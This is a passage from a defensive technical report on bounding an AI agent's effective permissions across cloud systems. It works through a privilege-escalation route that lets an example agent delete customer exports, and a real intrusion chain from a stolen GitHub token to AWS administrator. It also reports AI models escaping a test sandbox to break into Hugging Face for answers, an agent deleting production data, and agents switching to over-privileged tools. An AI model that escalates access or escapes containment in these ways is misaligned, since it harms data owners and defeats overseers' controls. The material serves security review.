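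A hypergraph can also represent such steps, because its edges, called hyperedges, can join more than two items. One hyperedge could start from both "create a function" and "pass this role" and end at the role, and the search would follow it only if the agent had both permissions. *Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* (Sitharaman, Karim and colleagues, 2025) proposes hypergraphs for analysing cloud permissions, but its hyperedges mainly group users, roles and resources. A path in that model moves from one hyperedge to the next through a shared member, so it doesn't by itself require the agent to hold every permission in a set.

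### The calculation for `ops-agent`

The trust policy of `deploy-role` accepts workflows from any branch of `infra`. The Lambda function `billing-job` runs every night under the AWS role `billing-role`, which can get and delete objects in the bucket `customer-exports`. None of the secrets the agent can read contains another credential, and the workflow in `infra` receives no stored secrets. No other AWS or Vault role accepts `payments-api` or workflows from `infra`.

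The count leaves out identities that add no pairs, such as the default service account in `payments`, which has no permissions of its own, and the workflow's GitHub token, which can do only what the agent's own token can already do.

| Round | New identity | What leads to it | New pairs | Total identities | Total pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The four starting identities | | 8 pairs of direct access | 4 | 8 |
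| 1 | `payments-api` | Create deployments in `payments` | Get secrets in `payments` | | |
| 1 | `deploy-role` | Write `infra` | Update the code of `billing-job` | | |
| 1 | Database login | Read `database/creds/payments-ro` | Read the payments database | 7 | 11 |
| 2 | `billing-role` | Update the code of `billing-job` | Get and delete objects in `customer-exports` | 8 | 13 |
| 3 | None | | None | 8 | 13 |

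**Round 1** uses only the permissions of the four starting identities. Three of them lead to `payments-api`, `deploy-role` and the database login. The AWS role leads to no new identity, because its one remaining permission is to read log files. There are now 7 identities and 11 pairs.

In **round 2**, we check which other identities the three new ones can reach. The secrets in `payments` hold no credentials for other systems, and the database login can only read data. But `deploy-role` can change the code of `billing-job`. The next time the function runs, the new code will have the permissions of `billing-role`. This adds one identity and two pairs, for a total of 8 identities and 13 pairs.

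**Round 3** checks `billing-role`. It can read and delete customer exports but can't assume another role or change any code or policy, and the exports contain no credentials. The round adds nothing, so the loop ends.

No grant to any of the agent's starting identities names `customer-exports`. A reviewer who searched the AWS policies for that name would find `billing-role` and might reasonably conclude that only the billing job could delete the exports. To connect the bucket to the agent, the reviewer would also need to know about the App's access to `infra`, the workflow, `deploy-role`'s trust policy and its permission to update the function, and the role the function runs as.

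The permissions boundary on `ops-agent-role` stops the agent from deleting log files, as its author intended, but it doesn't restrict the route through GitHub, which lets the agent delete customers' data.

### From a stolen GitHub token to AWS administrator

Intruders used a similar route in a real attack in 2025. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) describes how a group that Google tracks as UNC6426 went from a developer's stolen GitHub token to full control of a company's AWS environment in less than 72 hours. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated the attack, which had four main links:

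1. **From a software package to a developer's token.** Another, unidentified group had put malicious code into a package for Nx, a popular set of software-building tools. An employee's code editor had an Nx plugin, which triggered an update that ran the code. It stole the developer's personal access token for GitHub and uploaded it to a public repository.
2. **From the token to a service account.** Two days later, UNC6426 explored the company's GitHub environment. It used a tool that runs malicious workflows to extract stored secrets, and obtained the credentials of a GitHub service account.
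3. **From GitHub to AWS.** The next day, the group used the service account to obtain temporary credentials for an AWS deployment role, through the trust link that the company's own workflows used.
4. **From the deployment role to administrator.** The role could deploy infrastructure through CloudFormation, an AWS service that creates resources from a template. UNC6426 deployed a template whose only purpose was to create a new role with AWS's administrator policy.

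As administrator, the group copied files from storage buckets, shut down production servers and databases, and decrypted application keys. It also made the company's internal GitHub repositories public. The company detected the activity three days after the first compromise and removed the intruders.

Both the trust link and the deployment role served legitimate purposes. Google Cloud blames the breadth of the role's permissions. A reviewer who followed the links from the developer's token could have found the problem in advance. The attack began with malware, but an agent with the same token would have had the same access.

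The case shows that such a chain can work from end to end, but not how often it happens. In the cloud and online-software incidents Mandiant investigated in the second half of 2025, attackers got in through compromised software packages in 3% of cases and through stolen credentials in 21%.

Google Cloud advises against letting a deployment role create new CloudFormation stacks (sets of resources defined by a template) if it only needs to update existing infrastructure. This may protect less than it seems to, because SpecterOps notes that if a stack deploys under a privileged role, anyone who can update the stack effectively has that role. A reviewer therefore has to trace permission to update stacks just as they trace permission to create them.

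### When the loop ends

If the agent can obtain only identities that already exist, the loop must end. Every round except the last adds at least one identity, so an agent that starts with k of a company's m identities needs at most m − k + 1 rounds. In the example, the agent starts with 4 of 8 identities, so the limit is 5 rounds, and the loop takes 3.

In its last step, UNC6426 created a new role. An agent that can do this isn't limited to a fixed list of identities. It could keep creating roles, using each one to create the next, so a program that adds each new role to the set I might never stop.

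Even `ops-agent` can create identities, because Vault makes a new database login each time the agent reads `database/creds/payments-ro`. The example treats all these logins as one identity to avoid an endless loop. This leaves out no reachable actions, because Vault creates every login from the same stored instruction, with the same permissions.

New AWS roles are harder to group because their permissions can differ. If an agent can create a role, give it any policy and assume it, the reviewer can stop listing roles and record that the agent controls the account, as AWSHound does. If a mandatory permissions boundary or another control limits the roles the agent can create, the reviewer can add one hypothetical role with every permission the limit allows.

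An agent that can rewrite policies may change which pairs an identity is allowed after the reviewer has counted them, for example by removing a boundary or deleting a deny rule. For each identity whose policies the agent can edit, the reviewer should therefore count the most access the identity could have after any edit the agent can make. In Vault, these edits include removing policies, because a token can sometimes do more with fewer of them.

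### What can be decided in general

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied this problem in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), where they describe permissions as a table. Each row is a subject, such as a running program, and each column is an object that a subject might access, which can be another subject. Each cell contains the rights, such as read or write, that the subject has over the object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects.

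In the paper, Harrison and colleagues ask whether any sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that didn't have it. If none could, the system is safe for that right. They prove that this question is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system.

The proof uses a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Each subject in the table represents one square of the tape. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol on its square and, if the machine is at that square, the machine's state. Commands change these rights as the machine would change its tape, and creating a subject adds another square. One right appears only if the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that could always decide safety could therefore decide whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm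 can do.

Harrison and colleagues note that the question may still be decidable for a particular system or a whole class of systems. A company can analyse its own AWS accounts, but nobody can write a tool that gives an exact answer for every possible set of permissions and rules.

Real systems also limit how many identities they can hold, which makes the question decidable but not necessarily practical to answer. Even if commands can't create anything, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so the time needed to solve it can probably grow exponentially with the size of the table.

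Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* summarises a later result by Harrison and Ruzzo for systems in which commands can add rights and create subjects and objects, but never remove any. Safety is still undecidable if each command may check two rights, but becomes decidable if each checks only one. Steps that need several permissions therefore make safety harder to decide, as well as making the graph harder to draw.

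In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found two errors in the 1976 paper, neither of them in the main proof. One proof, about systems whose commands each make a single change, wrongly assumed that deletions could be ignored. If one command deletes a right and another adds it back, that counts as a leak under the paper's definition. Tripunitara and Li repaired the proof and also proved that it is undecidable whether a given subject can obtain a given right to a given object. That question is closer to what a reviewer wants to know about an agent, such as whether it can ever delete the objects in `customer-exports`.

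The loop avoids these difficulties by solving a simpler problem. It never removes a pair it has added, and it groups identities that the agent could create. In the 1976 model, commands check only that rights are present, so extra rights in the table can't stop a command from running. Ignoring deletions can therefore overstate the agent's access but can't understate it. With a fixed set of subjects and objects, the loop eventually has no more rights to add and stops.

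The take-grant model is a classic example of a system that is easy to analyse. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, explains that researchers developed it in response to the undecidability result. The model is a graph of active subjects and passive objects, with rights written on the edges. Only four rules can change it:

- **Take:** a subject with the take right over something can acquire any right which that thing has.
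- **Grant:** a subject with the grant right over something can give it any right the subject has.
- **Create:** a subject can create something new and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** a subject can give up rights it has.

An algorithm can decide in time proportional to the size of the graph whether one item could ever obtain a right over another, even though subjects can create new items without limit. Take and grant only pass on existing rights, and create gives rights only over the new item, so the algorithm only needs to check whether suitable take and grant edges connect the two items in the original graph.

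Some cloud permissions resemble the take and grant rules. Permission to run a pod as `payments-api` is much like a take right over that account. Kubernetes normally lets an account create roles only with permissions it already has, which resembles the grant rule, but an account with `escalate` is exempt from this limit. In AWS, an identity that can create roles and attach any policy can give a new role permissions that the identity itself lacks. A reviewer can ignore newly created identities if the system keeps to rules like take and grant, but otherwise has to group them and accept a less exact answer.

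Bishop extends the take-grant model to information, which can move without a transfer of rights. If a program copied customer data from `customer-exports` into `app-logs`, `ops-agent` could read it there using only its direct access. The loop would count the same pairs as before, because it records permission to read a bucket but not what other programs write to it.

### Which tools do the calculation

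Tools that map access differ in how many systems they cover and in whether they work out what the policies allow or only record how things are connected:

| Tool | Systems | What it evaluates or records | What its search follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWSHound | AWS | Applies AWS's policy rules to each identity | Chains of identities and resources |
| GitHound | GitHub | Records roles, branch rules, workflows and token grants | Chains within GitHub and into cloud accounts |
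| PMapper | AWS | Simulates AWS authorisation, including service control policies | Chains of users and roles |
| Cartography | More than 30 platforms | Records relationships without checking that policies allow the access | Recorded relationships |
| Hypergraph proposal | Simulated AWS-like policies | Calculates permissions from groups of users, roles and resources | Chains of roles and resources |

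The descriptions of PMapper and Cartography come from SpecterOps, which makes the competing tools AWSHound and GitHound. SpecterOps says it hasn't checked how thoroughly PMapper evaluates policies.

Cartography's broad coverage helps find possible links, but the reviewer then has to test each one against limits such as the permissions boundary on `deploy-role`.

AWSHound, which SpecterOps released in August 2026, shows that evaluating policies is practical for a large company. A run on more than 500 accounts took roughly 15 minutes. Building the edges took 13 of those minutes because the program had to check the policies before drawing each edge.

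AWSHound's path search follows only the 36 kinds of edge that give an attacker a new position. For example, it ignores the edge showing that a role's trust policy names an identity, but follows a separate edge showing that the identity can assume the role. The other kinds remain in the graph for reviewers to query.

Some policies depend on details that aren't available to AWSHound in advance, such as the caller's network address. In these cases, it keeps any allow that might apply and ignores any deny that might not apply. This suits an upper bound, but some of the paths it reports won't work in practice.

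The hypergraph proposal is much less mature. Sitharaman and colleagues report that their method analysed a simulated system with 4,000 users in 0.12 seconds, compared with 0.45 seconds for an ordinary graph based on the same access-control standard. But the hypergraph had about 252,000 hyperedges, compared with 4,000 edges in the ordinary graph, and the time to build it grows with the square of the system's size. They argue that this is worthwhile if a company builds the hypergraph once and queries it many times. However, permissions change often, and the paper leaves efficient updating to future work.

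The proposal's speed claim also depends on proof sketches that assume users and resources fall into a fairly small number of groups. The tests used artificial policies, and the method doesn't yet follow links between clouds, although the title includes "multi-cloud". AWSHound's results come from a real organisation, so they are better evidence of what a reviewer can do now.

Reviewers can combine data from several of these tools in BloodHound, SpecterOps' program for searching graphs of access. BloodHound accepts data from AWSHound, GitHound and third-party collectors such as AtlassianHound, which SpecterOps lists for Jira and Confluence. SpecterOps' *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (2026) announces AWS support for the paid edition, which already covered GitHub and the login service Okta. The AWS support evaluates the main policy types together and includes the roles that EKS workloads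 can assume.

*Taming the Attack Graph* (Crandell, 2025) describes organising such a combined graph by giving each technology its own part and adding edges wherever an identity in one part leads to an identity in another. Password vaults and similar stores are hard to fit into this structure because a single store may lead to dozens of systems. Crandell encountered this problem while testing a company's defences. The testers used an administrator's GitHub token to reach a list of leaked secrets, then tried the Google Cloud credentials on it until one had the access they needed.

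Crandell suggests breaking such a store into individual secrets and linking each one to the identity it unlocks, and has released SecretHound, a BloodHound extension, for modelling them. The same method works for Vault. The graph should have an edge for each secret that holds a credential, instead of one edge from `secret/*` to "other systems". In the example, no secret holds a credential, so there would be no such edges.

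No published tool appears to evaluate AWS, Kubernetes, GitHub and Vault by their own rules and follow every link between them. The commercial product Veza covers part of the gap. Veza's *HashiCorp Vault* describes how the product works out effective permissions within Vault and lists connections to other services. It is unconfirmed whether Veza can also evaluate the other three systems and follow a chain through all four, so a company considering it should test it on a case like `ops-agent`.

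In the example, AWSHound and GitHound together should find most of the route to `customer-exports` if the reviewer turns on storage bucket collection. They wouldn't find `payments-api` or the database login, because AWSHound doesn't read Kubernetes permissions and neither tool covers Vault. The reviewer would have to work out those two links separately, but could add them to the same graph because BloodHound lets users define new kinds of node and edge. BloodHound's path search treats each edge as sufficient by itself, so the reviewer should add an edge only after checking all the conditions for that step.

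## Why the result is an upper bound, and when it fails to be one

The loop found 13 operation-resource pairs for `ops-agent`. If four assumptions hold, anything the agent does through AWS, Kubernetes, GitHub and Vault, or with a credential it gets from them, is one of those 13 pairs:

- **Complete list.** The inventory includes every credential the agent starts with or could find, including any inside the secrets it can read.
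- **Correct rules.** The reviewer has worked out correctly what each permission allows and which identities it leads to.
- **Working enforcement.** Each system refuses every request that its rules don't allow.
- **No outside changes.** Nobody but the agent has changed a policy, identity, secret or job since the reviewer collected the data.

The agent's own changes need no assumption, because the loop already counts the identities it could create and the policies it could edit.

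The argument follows the agent from its first action. I and P are the sets of identities and pairs that the loop ends with.

1. Every identity the agent starts with is in I (complete list).
2. A system performs an operation for one of these identities only if its rules allow that pair (working enforcement).
3. The loop put every such pair in P (correct rules, no outside changes).
4. If the agent obtains another identity, it does so using identities in I and pairs in P, because it has nothing else to use. The loop stopped only when I contained every identity the agent could obtain this way, so the new one is in I too (complete list, correct rules, working enforcement, no outside changes).
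5. Steps 2 to 4 apply again to the new identity and to any that it leads to, so the agent never gets outside the two sets.

None of these steps depends on what the agent is trying to do or how capable it is.

Under the assumptions, the agent can't perform any pair that is missing from P, but it may be unable to perform some pairs in P. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro describe the possible answers from such a bound as a reliable "no" or a "maybe".

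### Why the set is usually too large

A permission is no use if the request can't reach the system. AWSHound doesn't collect the firewall rules and routing tables that determine which machines can connect to each other. `ops-agent` can obtain a login for the payments database, but if the network blocks its pod from connecting, it can't use the login from there. The reviewer should still hesitate to remove the pair, because Kubernetes network rules usually select pods by their labels, and `ops-agent` can create a deployment whose pods have different labels.

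Other steps require knowledge. For example, `payments-api` must know a secret's name to get the secret. Miller and Shapiro treat data differently from other things a program might access, because knowledge rather than permission limits access to data. A program that can work out a number can use it, even if the number is somebody's private key. The bound already assumes that the agent can find the names of secrets. But a long random key is practically impossible to guess, so the bound needs to include only the keys that the agent could read somewhere.

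Some steps also require skill, so a weak model might fail somewhere on the route from `infra` to the customer exports, and a well-behaved one has no reason to try it. But if the reviewer leaves out the route for either reason, the result depends on a prediction about the model, and the company might replace that model next month without changing any permissions.

### Conditions that nobody can check in advance

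Many AWS policies allow or deny an operation only under certain conditions. A reviewer can check some of these conditions from the collected data. In SpecterOps' demonstration organisation, one user can change a function's code only if the function has the tag `Environment=dev`, and the data includes the function's tags. Other conditions depend on details of the request, such as the caller's network address, so a reviewer can't check them before somebody makes the request.

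Three-valued evaluation handles this by marking each condition as true, false or unknown. AWS applies a policy statement only if all its conditions are met, so a single false condition makes the whole statement false. If no condition is false but at least one is unknown, the statement is unknown. AWSHound then keeps or drops the statement:

| Value of the statement | If it allows the operation | If it denies the operation |
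|---|---|---|
| True | Keep | Keep |
| False | Drop | Drop |
| Unknown | Keep | Drop |

SpecterOps describes this as leaning toward the attacker.

The formula for AWS permissions shows why this choice gives an upper bound. Adding a pair to any of the allowed sets, or removing one from `Denied`, can make the result larger but never smaller. AWSHound's choice makes the allowed sets as large, and `Denied` as small, as any request could make them, so the result includes every pair that AWS might allow.

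The opposite choice gives a lower bound, which contains only the pairs that AWS would allow whatever the details of the request:

```
Upper bound: keep allows that are true or unknown,
             and denies that are true
Lower bound: keep allows that are true,
             and denies that are true or unknown
```

If a pair is in the upper bound but not the lower one, the answer depends on a condition that the reviewer can investigate.

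Suppose the company removed the permissions boundary from `ops-agent-role` and instead added a deny that stops callers outside its network from deleting from `app-logs`. AWSHound can't determine the caller's address in advance, so it would drop the deny and report that the role can delete the logs. If `ops-agent` runs inside the network, the report is correct, and a reviewer who relied on the deny would have missed that the agent can delete them.

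Judging each statement separately can also keep pairs in the result that no request could use. If an identity policy allows an operation only from inside the network, and a boundary allows it only from outside, a request can meet either condition but not both. A solver like the one behind Access Analyzer could rule this pair out, because it looks for a single request that satisfies all the policies.

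AWSHound records the conditions on each edge of its graph, so a reviewer can see what a route depends on. SpecterOps calls such routes hypothetical because they depend on these conditions.

### The same tool can also miss access

AWSHound doesn't always assume the worst when information is missing. SpecterOps acknowledges that it treats an uncollected key policy in the opposite way from an unknown condition. Several of its other choices also leave out access:

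| Missing information | What AWSHound does | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Details of a future request | Keeps possible allows and drops uncertain denies | Too much access |
| Organisation-wide policies, if the user skips them | Applies no limits from them | Too much access |
| Firewall rules and network routes | Ignores these limits | Too much access |
| A key policy it couldn't collect | Treats it as a refusal | Too little access |
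| The value of a stored secret | Records who can read the secret but follows no path from it | Too little access |
| An account it couldn't enter | Logs the failure and skips the account | Too little access |
| Some services that run code, such as CodeBuild and ECS | Doesn't collect them yet | Too little access |

These choices make sense for finding attack paths. AWSHound never reads the values of secrets, so it can't determine which identity, if any, a secret gives access to. Drawing an edge from every secret to every identity would make the graph useless.

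One missing route is enough to make an upper bound wrong, even if the bound includes extra pairs elsewhere. The reviewer therefore has to fill every gap that could hide access. If AWSHound couldn't collect a key policy, the reviewer should read the policy some other way or assume the agent can use the key.

### The example with one stored credential

In the example so far, none of the secrets that `ops-agent` can read contains another credential. Suppose instead that `secret/dev/backup-key` holds an access key for an AWS user called `backup-user`, which can get and delete objects in the bucket `db-backups`. The backups contain no credentials. The loop now gives:

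| Round | New identities | New pairs | Total identities | Total pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The four starting identities | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | `payments-api`, `deploy-role`, database login, `backup-user` | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| 2 | `billing-role` | 2 | 9 | 15 |
| 3 | None | 0 | 9 | 15 |

A search that stops at stored secrets would still find only 13 pairs. It would miss the agent's ability to delete the company's backups.

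The two versions of the example have the same permissions and differ only in the contents of one secret. `ops-agent` could already read everything under `secret/*` except the production secrets, so anyone who can write to that part of Vault can increase the agent's effective access, perhaps without knowing the agent exists.

The reviewer only needs to know which identity the key belongs to and doesn't need to see the key. The team that stored the secret may know. If nobody does, the reviewer should record the secret as unresolved, because the bound doesn't cover whatever the secret unlocks.

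### Permission and authority

An agent can also cause an operation without obtaining any identity permitted to perform it. Researchers have studied this problem in object-capability systems, where a program can act on something only if it holds a reference to it. Miller and Shapiro distinguish between permission, which covers what a program may do to the things it can access directly, and authority, which covers every effect it can cause, directly or through others.

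In their example, Alice has permission to read a password file but Bob doesn't. If Alice sends Bob copies of the file, he has the authority to read it despite having no permission. His authority depends on her behaviour as well as on the system's rules.

*Permity* (Nicol, 2026), a mailing-list discussion, includes another example from the computer scientist Alan Karp. Only an administrator and a web server have permission to read a home page's file, but anyone who visits the page can see the file's contents because the server reads and sends them. Someone who checked only permissions might conclude that the file was a safe place to keep secrets. Karp adds that a program's authority can change when another program behaves differently, even if all permissions stay the same.

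Effective access, as Parkinson and colleagues define it, includes everything an agent can cause, so it is a form of authority. The loop captures some indirect effects by following links, such as the one from `infra` to the workflow that runs its scripts. It misses cases where another person or system acts on the agent's output without the agent gaining a new identity.

An automated job is the simplest case. Suppose a nightly job deletes every test database named in a file in `infra`. `ops-agent` can't change the job's code or obtain its credentials, but it can add names to the file. If the job has permission to delete other databases and doesn't check the names, the agent can use it to delete those too. The loop would find no new identity, so the reviewer has to add the pairs directly.

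Other agents are harder to assess because their responses are hard to predict. One might read a ticket that `ops-agent` wrote and follow the instructions in it. Narasimha lists agents that pass on injected instructions among the threats to a Kubernetes cluster. A cautious reviewer therefore includes the other agent's entire effective access in the bound.

People can act on an agent's output as well. An engineer might read a recommendation from `ops-agent` and delete a storage volume, and the logs would show only the engineer's identity. If the reviewer counted everything the agent's readers have permission to do, the bound could cover most of the company's systems. The review is more useful if it explicitly excludes people's decisions and lists the points where the agent can influence them.

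In the example, no other agent or job acts on what `ops-agent` writes, apart from the workflow that the loop has already counted. The 13 pairs therefore cover what the agent can do itself, but not what it could persuade an engineer to do.

Miller and Shapiro describe two ways to bound authority. The first is based only on the arrangement of permissions and treats every program as hostile, as was done for the other agent above. The second also uses knowledge of how some programs behave, which gives a tighter bound. For example, a reviewer who has read the nightly job's code can limit the count to the deletions the job would perform. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of permission, authority and these kinds of bound.

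Like Miller and Shapiro's analysis, the loop leaves out covert channels, which are ways of passing information that a system's designers didn't intend, such as varying the timing of requests.

### How the assumptions fail

The PocketOS deletion shows how two of the assumptions can fail at once. An inventory of only the credentials someone had given the agent would have missed the token, which Abdelwahab describes as long-lived, and everything it allowed. The guarantees that Parkinson and colleagues aim to provide do not cover credentials missing from the inventory in this way.

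A reviewer who found the token might still have underestimated its access if they went by its purpose and counted only changes to domains. In heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, Crane says that Railway gave no warning of the token's wider access. Similarly, Kubernetes warns that `get` on `nodes/proxy` allows more than reading.

The same operation can also work differently depending on how someone requests it. Deleting a volume from Railway's dashboard took effect after 48 hours, but deleting it through the API took effect immediately. A reviewer who had tried only the dashboard would have recorded the deletion as reversible.

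The bound assumes that systems enforce their rules, but a software flaw can let an agent get around them. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that during an internal test of their hacking ability, its models had used a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied packages to escape from an isolated environment. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the test's answers. The environment's rules gave the models no direct internet access, so a bound based on those rules would have ruled out the intrusion.

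The data behind a bound can also go out of date without anyone at the company changing anything. AWS writes some policies that customers can attach to their roles but can't edit. According to AWS, an update to one of these policies affects every identity that has it. One such policy, *ReadOnlyAccess*, was at version 185 after an edit on 18 May 2026 and had reached version 188 by 21 July. A company that used it would have had to check three new versions in about two months.

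AWS added 145 permissions to the policy for its own support systems on 8 December 2025 and another 105 on 29 January 2026.

Updates can also be mistakes. In December 2021, AWS (2021) accidentally gave the same support policy permission to read objects in customers' storage buckets, and removed it less than nine hours later. A reviewer who collected policies once a day could have missed the change. AWS says the permission could not have been used, because only certain support systems can assume the role and they have no function for reading those objects. An upper bound based on the policy would still have needed to include the permission.

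A company can avoid this kind of change by writing its own policies. It should also repeat the calculation whenever a policy, trust link or stored credential changes, not just on a fixed schedule.

Current data can also mislead a reviewer. If an administrator removed the agent's access to a secret yesterday, today's policies don't show that the agent may already have read it. Parkinson and colleagues point out that information stays in an agent's context after the agent loses permission to read it. The inventory should therefore keep every credential the agent could have read earlier until that credential expires or someone revokes it.

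### Whether such a loose bound is useful

The list is useful even if the agent will never do most of the things on it, because it also rules actions out. `ops-agent` can't delete log files, change the payments database or read the production secrets in Vault. The reviewer can trace these limits to the permissions boundary, the read-only database login and the deny on `secret/prod/*`, respectively.

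Testing an agent can't establish an upper bound on what it can do. An agent that deletes nothing in 1,000 test runs might still delete something in the next, especially if it reads an instruction that the tests didn't include. The bound from effective access applies to that run too, if its assumptions hold.

A bound that is too loose can still lead to bad decisions. Miller and Shapiro argue that researchers wrongly concluded that capability systems couldn't enforce some basic policies, such as withdrawing access after granting it, because their analyses treated every program as hostile and overlooked programs meant to enforce those policies. A reviewer would make the same mistake by counting everything an administrator's database login allows when a tool server uses that login only to run one fixed report. Counting only the report gives a more useful bound, but the reviewer then has to trust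 the server's code.

In Narasimha's proposed design, the agent is completely untrusted, but other components still have to be trusted, including the Kubernetes control plane, the operating-system kernel on each node, the software that applies policies, and the identity provider. A company can test and update these components without predicting what the model will do.

The same 13 pairs apply if the company replaces the model behind `ops-agent`, as long as the assumptions still hold, because the calculation doesn't depend on the model's ability. However, a more capable model is more likely to find a forgotten credential or a flaw in the software that enforces the rules, so confidence in the assumptions should be lower.

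## Comparing effective access with recorded use

`ops-agent` can reach 13 operation-resource pairs. To find out how many it uses, a reviewer searches 90 days of logs from all four systems. By default, each system leaves some actions out of its logs. A missing entry can therefore mean that the agent didn't perform the action or that the system didn't record it, so the reviewer should first check what each log covered during the period.

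### What each log leaves out

AWS's CloudTrail service records requests to AWS. It separates management events, such as changing a function's code, from data events, such as reading or deleting an object in a storage bucket. According to AWS's *Logging data events*, CloudTrail doesn't log data events unless the customer turns this on, which costs extra. By default, it has no record of `ops-agent` reading files in `app-logs`. The console's event history, which covers 90 days, never shows data events, so the reviewer has to query the stored logs. AWS's *Logging management events* also describes an option to store only write events, which would leave out reads of settings and policies.

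AWS also shows when each role last tried to use a service, going back at least 400 days in most regions. This record is quicker to check but less detailed. For `ops-agent-role`, it would show that the agent had contacted the storage service, but not which bucket it used or whether it read or deleted anything. It also includes requests that AWS refused.

A Kubernetes API server logs nothing until an administrator gives it an audit policy, which lists the requests to record and how much detail to keep (Kubernetes' *Auditing* describes the levels). On EKS, AWS doesn't send the audit log to its log storage service by default. At the "Metadata" level, the log shows that `ops-agent` created a deployment but not which service account the deployment's pods run as, because that is in the body of the request. The "Request" level includes the body. Direct requests to the kubelet or to etcd, the database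 where Kubernetes stores the cluster's data, bypass the audit log.

GitHub's organisation audit log keeps most events for 180 days, but Git events, such as cloning a repository or pushing a change, for only seven. A company that wants a 90-day record of `ops-agent` reading `infra` has to copy these events elsewhere before GitHub deletes them. Reading a file through GitHub's API isn't a Git event, so the company has to log API requests too.

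Vault records nothing until an administrator turns on an audit device, its term for a log destination. It then records requests and responses but hashes most of the values in them to keep secrets out of the log. Vault can't record what a client does with a database login after receiving it. The client's queries appear only in the database's own log, if it keeps one.

### Following one agent through several identities

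A log entry records the identity that made the request, not the agent behind it. The reviewer should therefore search for all eight identities that `ops-agent` can obtain, not just the four it starts with. Other software also uses `payments-api`, `deploy-role` and `billing-role`, so the reviewer has to check which of the actions under these identities came from the agent.

If `ops-agent` deleted customer exports by the route through GitHub, it would leave these records:

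1. GitHub logs the App pushing a change to `infra`, and a workflow run starts from that change.
2. CloudTrail logs the workflow exchanging its identity token for the credentials of `deploy-role`. The entry includes the token's subject, which names the repository.
3. CloudTrail logs `deploy-role` changing the code of `billing-job`.
4. If data events are on for `customer-exports`, CloudTrail logs `billing-role` deleting the objects.

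The last entry looks like part of an ordinary nightly run. To connect it to the agent, the reviewer has to notice that the function's code changed beforehand and trace that change to `infra`. Reviewers can search AWS's event history by access key or session name, which helps them collect the management events from one `deploy-role` session.

The records of the route through Kubernetes have a similar gap. The audit log shows `ops-agent` creating a deployment, then a built-in Kubernetes controller creating the pods, then `payments-api` reading a secret. To trace a database login, the reviewer can have Vault hash the username from the database's log, then search Vault's log for that hash.

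### The three counts for `ops-agent`

The company had the necessary logging on for the whole 90 days, including data events for both buckets and a copy of GitHub's Git events. The logs show 4 pairs:

| Group | Pairs | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded use | Get pods; list pods; get from `app-logs`; read `infra` | 4 |
| Direct access with no recorded use | Create deployments; write `infra`; read `secret/*` except `secret/prod/*`; read `database/creds/payments-ro` | 4 |
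| Access only through other identities | Get secrets in `payments`; update the code of `billing-job`; read the payments database; get and delete objects in `customer-exports` | 5 |

Recorded use is thus 4 of the 8 pairs of direct access, which are themselves part of the 13 pairs of effective access.

The gap between 4 and 8 consists of permissions the agent was granted but hasn't used. The reviewer should ask the agent's owner what each one is for. If nobody can give a reason for a permission, the company can probably remove it. If the agent needs it for a rare task, the owner should write that down so that the next reviewer doesn't have to ask.

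The gap between 8 and 13 is different because nobody granted those five pairs to the agent. Its owner probably doesn't know that it can delete customer exports, so can't explain why it would need to. The reviewer should instead look at the links that lead to the pairs, such as the trust policy of `deploy-role`, and ask the teams that manage those links whether they need to be so broad.

The comparison can also reveal problems with the agent or the calculation. If the logs showed `ops-agent` using one of those five pairs, it would have acted through another identity, and someone should find out why. If they showed a pair outside the 13, the upper bound would be wrong, perhaps because the inventory missed a credential. Refused requests don't count as use, but they are worth reading because they can show what the permissions boundary stopped, such as an attempt by the agent to delete from `app-logs`.

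### Published measurements of unused permissions

The best-known figures are several years old and measure different things. Microsoft's figure for 2023 is that cloud identities used 1% of their permissions. The figure for GitHub workflows in 2022 is that 99.8% had more permissions than they needed, which would count a workflow with only one unnecessary permission.

More recently, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, studied 789 AWS Lambda applications collected from public GitHub repositories in October 2025. They used a program to analyse each application's code and work out which permissions it needed. Developers had granted 538,390 permissions in total, but the code needed only 1,896.

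Wildcards account for most of that difference. Applications that used them to grant actions had about 2,878 permissions on average, compared with 15 for the rest. The median is a better guide to a typical case, and the median application had 9 permissions and needed 1. In one application that Yeboah-Duako and Datta examined closely, 517 of 570 permissions were for a deployment service, although the running functions needed only 5 permissions. The paper gives different averages in its introduction and its results, but the gap is large in both.

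This comparison is between permissions and what the code needs, not logged use, so it doesn't update Microsoft's figure. The method also requires code that determines in advance which requests a program can make, and an agent has no such code. No published measurement from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare AI agents' permissions with their logged use. The 1Password survey is about agents, but it relies on what staff reported.

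### Why past use is weaker evidence for an agent

Logs that cover every kind of run of a fixed program are good evidence of which permissions it will need. But an agent can use its permissions differently when someone gives it a new task, replaces its model or edits its instructions, or when a tool returns an error.

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested how agents choose between tools with different permissions. They built 544 simulated scenarios, each with one task and six tools, three with only ordinary permissions and three with broader ones. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager and can either use the normal personnel system or write straight to the database. Two AI models and human reviewers checked that every tool could complete the task by itself. The ordinary tools returned temporary errors that had nothing to do with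 permissions, and the agent had up to five turns.

Yang and colleagues counted the scenarios in which an agent used a broader tool before it had tried all the ordinary ones. Six of 11 models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The highest rate was 64.9%, for the small open model Qwen3-8B, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Even the models with low rates used broader tools much more often after errors. GPT-5.2 started with a broader tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two.

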